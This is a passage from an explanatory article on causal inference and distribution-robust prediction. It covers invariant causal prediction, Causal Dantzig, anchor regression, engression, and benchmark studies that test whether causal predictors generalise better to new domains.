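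Four Stanford statisticians, Qingyuan Zhao, Charles Zheng, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, tried the method on a well-known dataset of 11 signalling proteins. It made only three discoveries, and one of them was a known link. The researchers who collected the data had recovered 15 known links with their own method. For nine of the proteins, no set of predictors passed. The Stanford group suspected that the linear model was too restrictive.

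The authors attributed the problem to interventions that acted on the outcome. This explanation is incomplete, because the Stanford group had already left out the environments known to disturb the protein being studied. It would still hold if the experiments also affected proteins they did not target. The authors recommended comparing two environments at a time and combining the discoveries, with a correction for the number of comparisons, and said this gave results in reasonable agreement with the accepted network.

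### Hidden confounders

Hidden confounders also tend to leave no set of variables that passes the test, so the method again usually reports no causes. But it can report an indirect cause instead of the direct one, as in an example in the 2016 paper. The paper proves that the reported variables are still direct or indirect causes if effects never cancel out exactly.

Linbo Wang, Shizhe Chen and Ali Shojaie described a more serious problem. If both a variable and the outcome affect which cases enter the data, as when a hospital study includes only admitted patients, the method can report the variable as a cause when it has no effect. Meinshausen and his co-authors conceded that this would mislead anyone planning an intervention of a kind not found in the data.

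The ETH group developed two methods that allow for hidden confounders by restricting how the environments may differ. Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues (2015), in *backShift*, assumed that each environment adds random shifts to some of the variables, with unknown locations and sizes. Their method estimates a whole network and allows feedback, where two variables affect each other. Hidden confounders contribute equally to the covariances in every environment, so they cancel when one environment's covariances are subtracted from another's. If B is the table of direct effects and I is the identity matrix, what remains satisfies

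(I − B) × (difference in covariances) × (I − B)ᵀ = a table with zeros off the diagonal

The zeros follow from the method's assumption that shifts to different variables are uncorrelated. The method searches for the B that comes closest to producing these zeros in all environments at once. It needs at least three environments to find a unique answer.

In *Causal Dantzig*, Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017) used a similar subtraction to find the causes of a single outcome. Two environments can be enough. Suppose a hidden variable H with variance 1 affects both X and Y, so that X = H + U and Y = X + H + noise. The true effect of X on Y is 1. If the variance of U rises from 1 to 4, the variance of X rises from 2 to 5, and its covariance with Y rises from 3 to 6. Ordinary regression gives the wrong slope in both environments, 3/2 in the first and 6/5 in the second. Invariant causal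 prediction finds no invariant set, so it identifies no causes. Causal Dantzig divides the change in covariance by the change in variance, which gives the true effect, (6 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 1.

With several predictors, the method does the same calculation with matrices. It also works when the predictors are measured with error, if the errors are equally large in every environment. But it assumes that the environments only add something to the predictors and don't change how variables respond to one another. Fixing a gene's activity at zero, regardless of its regulators, breaks this assumption. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticize the method for depending on one type of intervention and on a linear model of the whole system.

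### The cost of testing every subset

Invariant causal prediction searches through subsets of the predictors. Twenty predictors have about a million subsets, and 30 have more than a billion. Rothenhäusler and colleagues put the method's practical limit at about 20 predictors. Their causal Dantzig method avoids the search. The 2016 paper suggested limiting the number of causes or first selecting promising variables with a method such as the Lasso. With preselection, the guarantee also depends on this first step not discarding a true cause.

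A greedy search is a natural shortcut that adds one variable at a time as long as the relationship becomes more stable. *sHAIL-Causal* (2026) reports a simulation in which more data fixed the errors of the exhaustive search but not those of the greedy search. The relationship varied slightly more between environments with only one of the two true causes included than with neither, so the greedy search would not add the first one. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) studies how difficult the search is in general. For a linear form of invariance, checking whether any single predictor is invariant is trivial, but finding out whether a large invariant set exists is hard.

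The exact Bayesian method in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) also goes through every subset, so the paper adds a faster approximation.

Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the search by taking one variable at a time and looking for the most nearly invariant set that excludes it. If even that set is clearly not invariant across environments, every invariant set must contain the variable, so the variable is a cause under the method's assumptions. Their algorithm discards whole families of subsets without testing each one, and it can certify how close its answer is to the best possible.

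## Prediction that holds up under change, 2017 to 2026

Invariant causal prediction and related methods are meant to identify the causes of an outcome. A hospital predicting which patients are likely to fall ill may not need to know the causes, but it does need a formula that still works next year. From about 2017, Meinshausen and his co-authors worked directly on making predictions that remain reliable when conditions change.

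### Causality as a worst case

One way to choose a reliable prediction formula is to list the distributions it may be applied to in future and pick the formula whose largest error over the list is smallest. This gives ordinary least squares if the list contains only the training distribution, and the causal formula if it contains every distribution that interventions on the predictors, however large, could produce.

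In the earlier example, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, the most accurate formula uses both variables. If someone sets X2 to 100, that formula's prediction is off by about 50, while the causal formula, which uses only X1, is unaffected. A large enough intervention can make any other formula's error arbitrarily large.

*Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* (Meinshausen, 2018), a five-page conference paper, presented causal models as the solution to a worst-case prediction problem. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2020) is a longer review built around the same idea. Under this view, a causal model protects against enormous changes but can predict less accurately when changes are small. In the example, the causal formula has twice the error variance of the formula with both predictors when nothing changes. Someone who expects only moderate changes would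 therefore give up accuracy for more protection than they need.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression lets the analyst choose how much to protect predictions against change. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues described the method in *Anchor regression* (2018, published in a journal in 2021). It uses an observed outside source of variation, called an anchor, such as the hospital a patient attended or the batch in which a laboratory processed a sample. The anchor can influence the other variables, but they do not influence it.

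The method splits the prediction error into the part that the anchor A explains in a linear regression and the part that is left over. It then chooses the coefficients that make

(mean square of the error not explained by A) + γ × (mean square of the error explained by A)

as small as possible. If A records the hospital, the explained part is each hospital's average error. A large γ therefore penalises a formula that systematically predicts too high in one hospital and too low in another, even if it does well overall.

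With γ = 1 the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. As γ grows, it approaches instrumental-variable regression, an old technique from economics that uses only the variation in the predictors that comes from A. That technique recovers causal effects if A affects the outcome only through the predictors and is unrelated to any hidden confounder. Anchor regression needs these assumptions for a causal interpretation of its coefficients, but not for its predictions.

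Suppose X = A + H + noise and Y = X + H + noise, where H is a hidden confounder and all the sources are independent with variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1. If the fitted slope is b, the prediction error is

Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H + (1 − b)(noise in X) + (noise in Y)

The part explained by A has mean square (1 − b)², and the rest has mean square (2 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1. Adding γ times the first to the second and minimising gives b = (3 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table compares three choices of γ on new data, first with the variance of A unchanged and then with it increased to 8.

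| Method | Slope | Mean squared error, variance of A still 1 | Mean squared error, variance of A now 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 4/3 | 1.67 | 2.44 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 8) | 1.1 | 1.83 | 1.90 |
| Causal limit (γ → ∞) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Least squares has the lowest error if nothing changes and the highest after the shift. The causal slope has the same error in both cases, but that error is lower than the error for γ = 8 only when the variance of A exceeds 18.

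In this example, anchor regression minimises exactly the mean squared error that would result if the variance of A were γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved a general version for linear causal models. The penalised error equals the worst mean squared error over all shifts that push the variables in the same directions as the anchor did in the training data, with a mean square up to γ times as large. So a fixed shift can be up to √γ times the anchor's typical effect, or about 2.8 times when γ = 8.

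The anchor may also act on the outcome or the hidden confounder, and then the causal coefficients can predict poorly. Suppose A acts on H instead of X, so that H = A + noise and X = H + noise, while Y = X + H + noise as before. The prediction error now contains (2 − b)H. With the causal slope of 1, the error grows as the variance of H increases, while a slope of 2 removes H from the error entirely. Anchor regression approaches a slope of 2 as γ grows, so here it gives stable predictions but not the causal effect of X on Y.

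However, if least squares and anchor regression agree, that is some evidence that the coefficients are causal. The paper proves that when the answer is the same for all values of γ, there is no hidden confounding between the predictors and the outcome, and the coefficients are causal. The slopes in the table differ, as expected with a hidden H.

The calculation takes little computing, because it amounts to ordinary least squares on transformed data. An analyst with more variables than observations can add a Lasso penalty. Martin Emil Jakobsen noticed that the formula's estimates coincide with the k-class estimators that economists had used since the 1950s. The guarantee about shifts provided a new reason to use those estimators.

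The main weakness of anchor regression is that the training data must already contain the kind of change that will occur later, even if in a milder form. For example, an anchor that records the hospital gives no protection against a new laboratory test that every hospital adopts next year. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang observe in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* that training data are rarely varied enough for such methods to determine the worst-case error. To set γ, the analyst also has to guess how large future shifts will be.

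Later work has loosened some of the restrictions. DRIG, a method by Xinwei Shen and co-workers, compares several environments with an undisturbed one and penalises the extra error in the disturbed ones. In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) pointed out that guarantees against shifts of limited size existed only for linear models, and developed an approach for nonlinear ones.

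### Images with misleading details

In image recognition, by contrast, none of the pixels are causal predictors, because a photograph does not cause the person in it to wear glasses. Image datasets also usually lack a record of which environment each photo came from.

*Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) divides an image's features into core features, whose relationship to the label stays the same, and style features, such as brightness, posture or image quality, which may change. The method uses the fact that some images show the same object or person, so it does not need a list of the style features. If two photos show the same woman wearing glasses, whatever differs between them is presumably style, and a good classifier should give both the same score. The method therefore penalizes the variance of predictions among images with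 the same label and identity.

To test this, they trained a neural network to recognise glasses in 20,000 photos of celebrities, after lowering the quality of the photos with glasses. The change was barely visible. On new photos with the same pattern, the ordinary network misclassified 2%. When they reversed the pattern and degraded the photos without glasses, it misclassified 65%, worse than guessing. The network trained with the penalty, which was computed from 5,000 grouped photos, misclassified 13% of the first set and 28% of the second.

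The penalty lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points if conditions stay the same and raises it by 37 if they reverse. On a mixture of the two, it would improve overall accuracy if more than about 23% of the new photos followed the reversed pattern.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tried to teach the network to ignore image quality by using copies of the same photo at different quality levels. Adding the copies to the ordinary training data made no noticeable difference, because low quality was still associated with glasses. Using the copies as groups for the penalty worked better than using different photos of the same person. This variant requires knowing in advance which detail is misleading, and an analyst who knows that would often have other remedies.

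### Engression

A model can also fail because new cases lie outside the range it was trained on. For such cases, a quantile regression forest, Meinshausen's earlier method for estimating a whole distribution, repeats its predictions from the edge of the training data, while a neural network can give almost any prediction. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) found conditions under which the training data contain information about cases slightly outside their range.

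The usual model is Y = g(X) + noise, where g is a curve. Engression instead relies on

Y = g(X + noise)

to which it can add a linear term. The noise now moves a case sideways along the curve before the outcome is produced, so some outcomes near the edge of the data come from parts of the curve beyond the edge.

Suppose g squares its input, the training values of X run from 1 to 3, and the noise lies between −1 and 1. The median outcome at X = 3 is 9. The highest outcomes at X = 2 also approach 9, so the noise must be able to raise the input from 2 to 3. At X = 3, the same noise can raise the input to 4. The highest outcomes there approach 16, so g(4) must be 16, although no training case had an X above 3.

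The argument uses the highest outcomes as well as the typical ones, so a method that fits only the average or the median would miss it. Engression trains a neural network that takes X and some random numbers and produces simulated outcomes. It minimises

(average distance between real and simulated outcomes) − ½ × (average distance between two simulated outcomes for the same X)

Without the second term, the network would do best by always producing the median. The second term rewards spread, and the total is smallest exactly when the simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real ones.

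Shen and Meinshausen proved that, with unlimited data, engression recovers the curve beyond the training range by up to the largest possible noise value, so it can extrapolate further when the noise is larger. The main assumptions are that noise is added to the input before the curve is applied and that the curve is smooth and either only rises or only falls, at least near the edge of the training range. The theorem also assumes symmetric noise. Under the same assumptions, ordinary regression and quantile regression can be arbitrarily wrong immediately outside that range.

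If the slope of the curve can't exceed a known limit L, engression has a smaller advantage over ordinary regression. At a distance d outside the observed range, the median from ordinary regression can be uncertain by L × d. The median from engression has no uncertainty until d exceeds the largest noise, and then its uncertainty grows at the same rate. Engression's predictions of the average become uncertain sooner, because an average also depends on the extreme outcomes.

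Analysts usually cannot observe whether noise enters before or after the curve is applied. Those who take the logarithm of an outcome before fitting a straight line already make a version of the assumption that it enters before. Shen and Meinshausen also worked out that, for a quadratic curve with training data at only two values of X, engression fits approximately a straight line if the noise is added afterwards. The line is wrong for a curve, but it is a tolerable fallback when ordinary regression has no unique answer.

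Using air quality data, they trained models on the quarter of cases with the lowest levels of one pollutant and predicted another pollutant in the rest. Engression stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training range, then drifted moderately. Ordinary regression with the same neural networks gave very different predictions from run to run, especially with more layers.

### A test on 16 real tasks

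Most of the evidence for robust prediction so far comes from theory or from shifts that the researchers created. In the report on a 2019 workshop, *Foundations and new horizons for causal inference*, Meinshausen, Peters and colleagues (2019) described a broader hope of using causal ideas to make machine learning generalise better to data that may differ from the training data.

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested this hope on 16 prediction tasks using tabular data, with outcomes such as diabetes, income, voting and death in hospital. Each dataset contained natural groups, so they could train a model on some groups and test it on another. They classified the predictors by consulting earlier research and a medical practitioner. In the diabetes task, for example, they counted education and former smoking as causes and high blood pressure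 as an effect. They considered obesity only arguably a cause, since diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain.

They then trained many kinds of models on the causes alone, on the larger set of arguable causes, and on all the predictors. The models that used all the predictors had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, both in the original groups and in the new ones.

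A model can be less accurate overall but lose less accuracy when conditions change, so Nastl and Hardt also measured the drop. In seven tasks the drop was significantly smaller with all the predictors than with the causes alone. It was smaller with the causes alone only for predicting deaths in hospital, where the model predicted the more common answer for nearly everyone. In 15 tasks the drops with the arguable causes and with all the predictors were indistinguishable. Adding known effects of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy in the new groups in all five tasks where such effects were available.

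In two hospital tasks, Nastl and Hardt chose only five causes from 7,491 predictors, and in seven of the 16 tasks the models based on causes mostly predicted the majority answer. This makes the comparison between the causes alone and the full set rather uneven. The arguable causes, which numbered 1,445 in the same hospital tasks, are a fairer test, and models using them did no better than models using the full set either.

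Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of the six tasks where it was tried, consistent with its low power elsewhere. In the eight tasks with enough training groups, five newer methods inspired by causality did not beat standard models trained on variables that are arguably causes. Anchor regression was not tested.

Nastl and Hardt, who thanked Meinshausen for comments on a draft, said their findings do not contradict the theory. The theory assumes that the data include all the direct causes and that the outcome arises in the same way everywhere, and they doubted that ordinary datasets meet these conditions. Their simulations also confirmed that causes predict best only after a strong shift. This agrees with the motivation for anchor regression, that causal coefficients are too conservative when changes are moderate. Their result is therefore strong evidence against restricting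 a model to causal predictors by default, but much weaker evidence against a compromise such as anchor regression.

### Replies and newer tests

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined income, public health insurance and voting, three of the tasks where the supposed causes had predicted worst. Many of these causes, including race and place of birth in the income data, had relationships with the outcome that changed a lot between groups. For many of the other predictors, the relationship hardly changed. They concluded that Nastl and Hardt had either mislabelled some causes or missed hidden confounders, so the test did not meet the conditions of the theory.

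This explains the result well, but it does not help someone who wants to use causal predictors. If careful readers of the research literature cannot pick out a stable set, others will probably struggle too.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the causal predictor kept its coefficient in the new data while the other predictors' coefficients changed sign. Using the causal predictor alone worked better in that case, but using all the predictors worked better when the signs stayed the same. Their formula also generates the outcome from the "non-causal" predictors, so the simulation compares stable relationships with unstable ones rather than causal relationships with non-causal ones.

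In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen (2024) asked which datasets can reveal an advantage of causal methods. The misleading correlations have to reverse in the new data, or at least become much weaker. When they reverse, models that are more accurate on the original data are not reliably more accurate on the new data. The photos of people with glasses meet this condition because Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen built the reversal in. Nastl and Hardt argued that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where these methods perform better, and named a few candidates, including predictions of hospital deaths after a change in the hospital's record system.

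In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (October 2026), Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues addressed the shortage of varied training data. Their method needs only one dataset, with no anchor and no record of environments. It assumes that the outcome is a causal function of the predictors plus noise that is independent of that function's value, so the function's errors have the same average size whether its predictions are high or low.

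The method creates artificial environments by giving more weight to cases with, say, low predictions, and penalises a formula whose average error changes as a result. Non-causal formulas can also pass this check, so identifying the causal one requires a further assumption. The check would also be unreliable in many economic datasets, where high incomes are harder to predict than low ones even when the formula uses the right causes.

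Yang and colleagues also combined their penalty with DRIG and tested the combination on human cells in which biologists had disturbed individual genes. The combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings. Experiments like this deliberately change parts of a system, so they resemble the interventions in the theory more closely than surveys of income or voting do.
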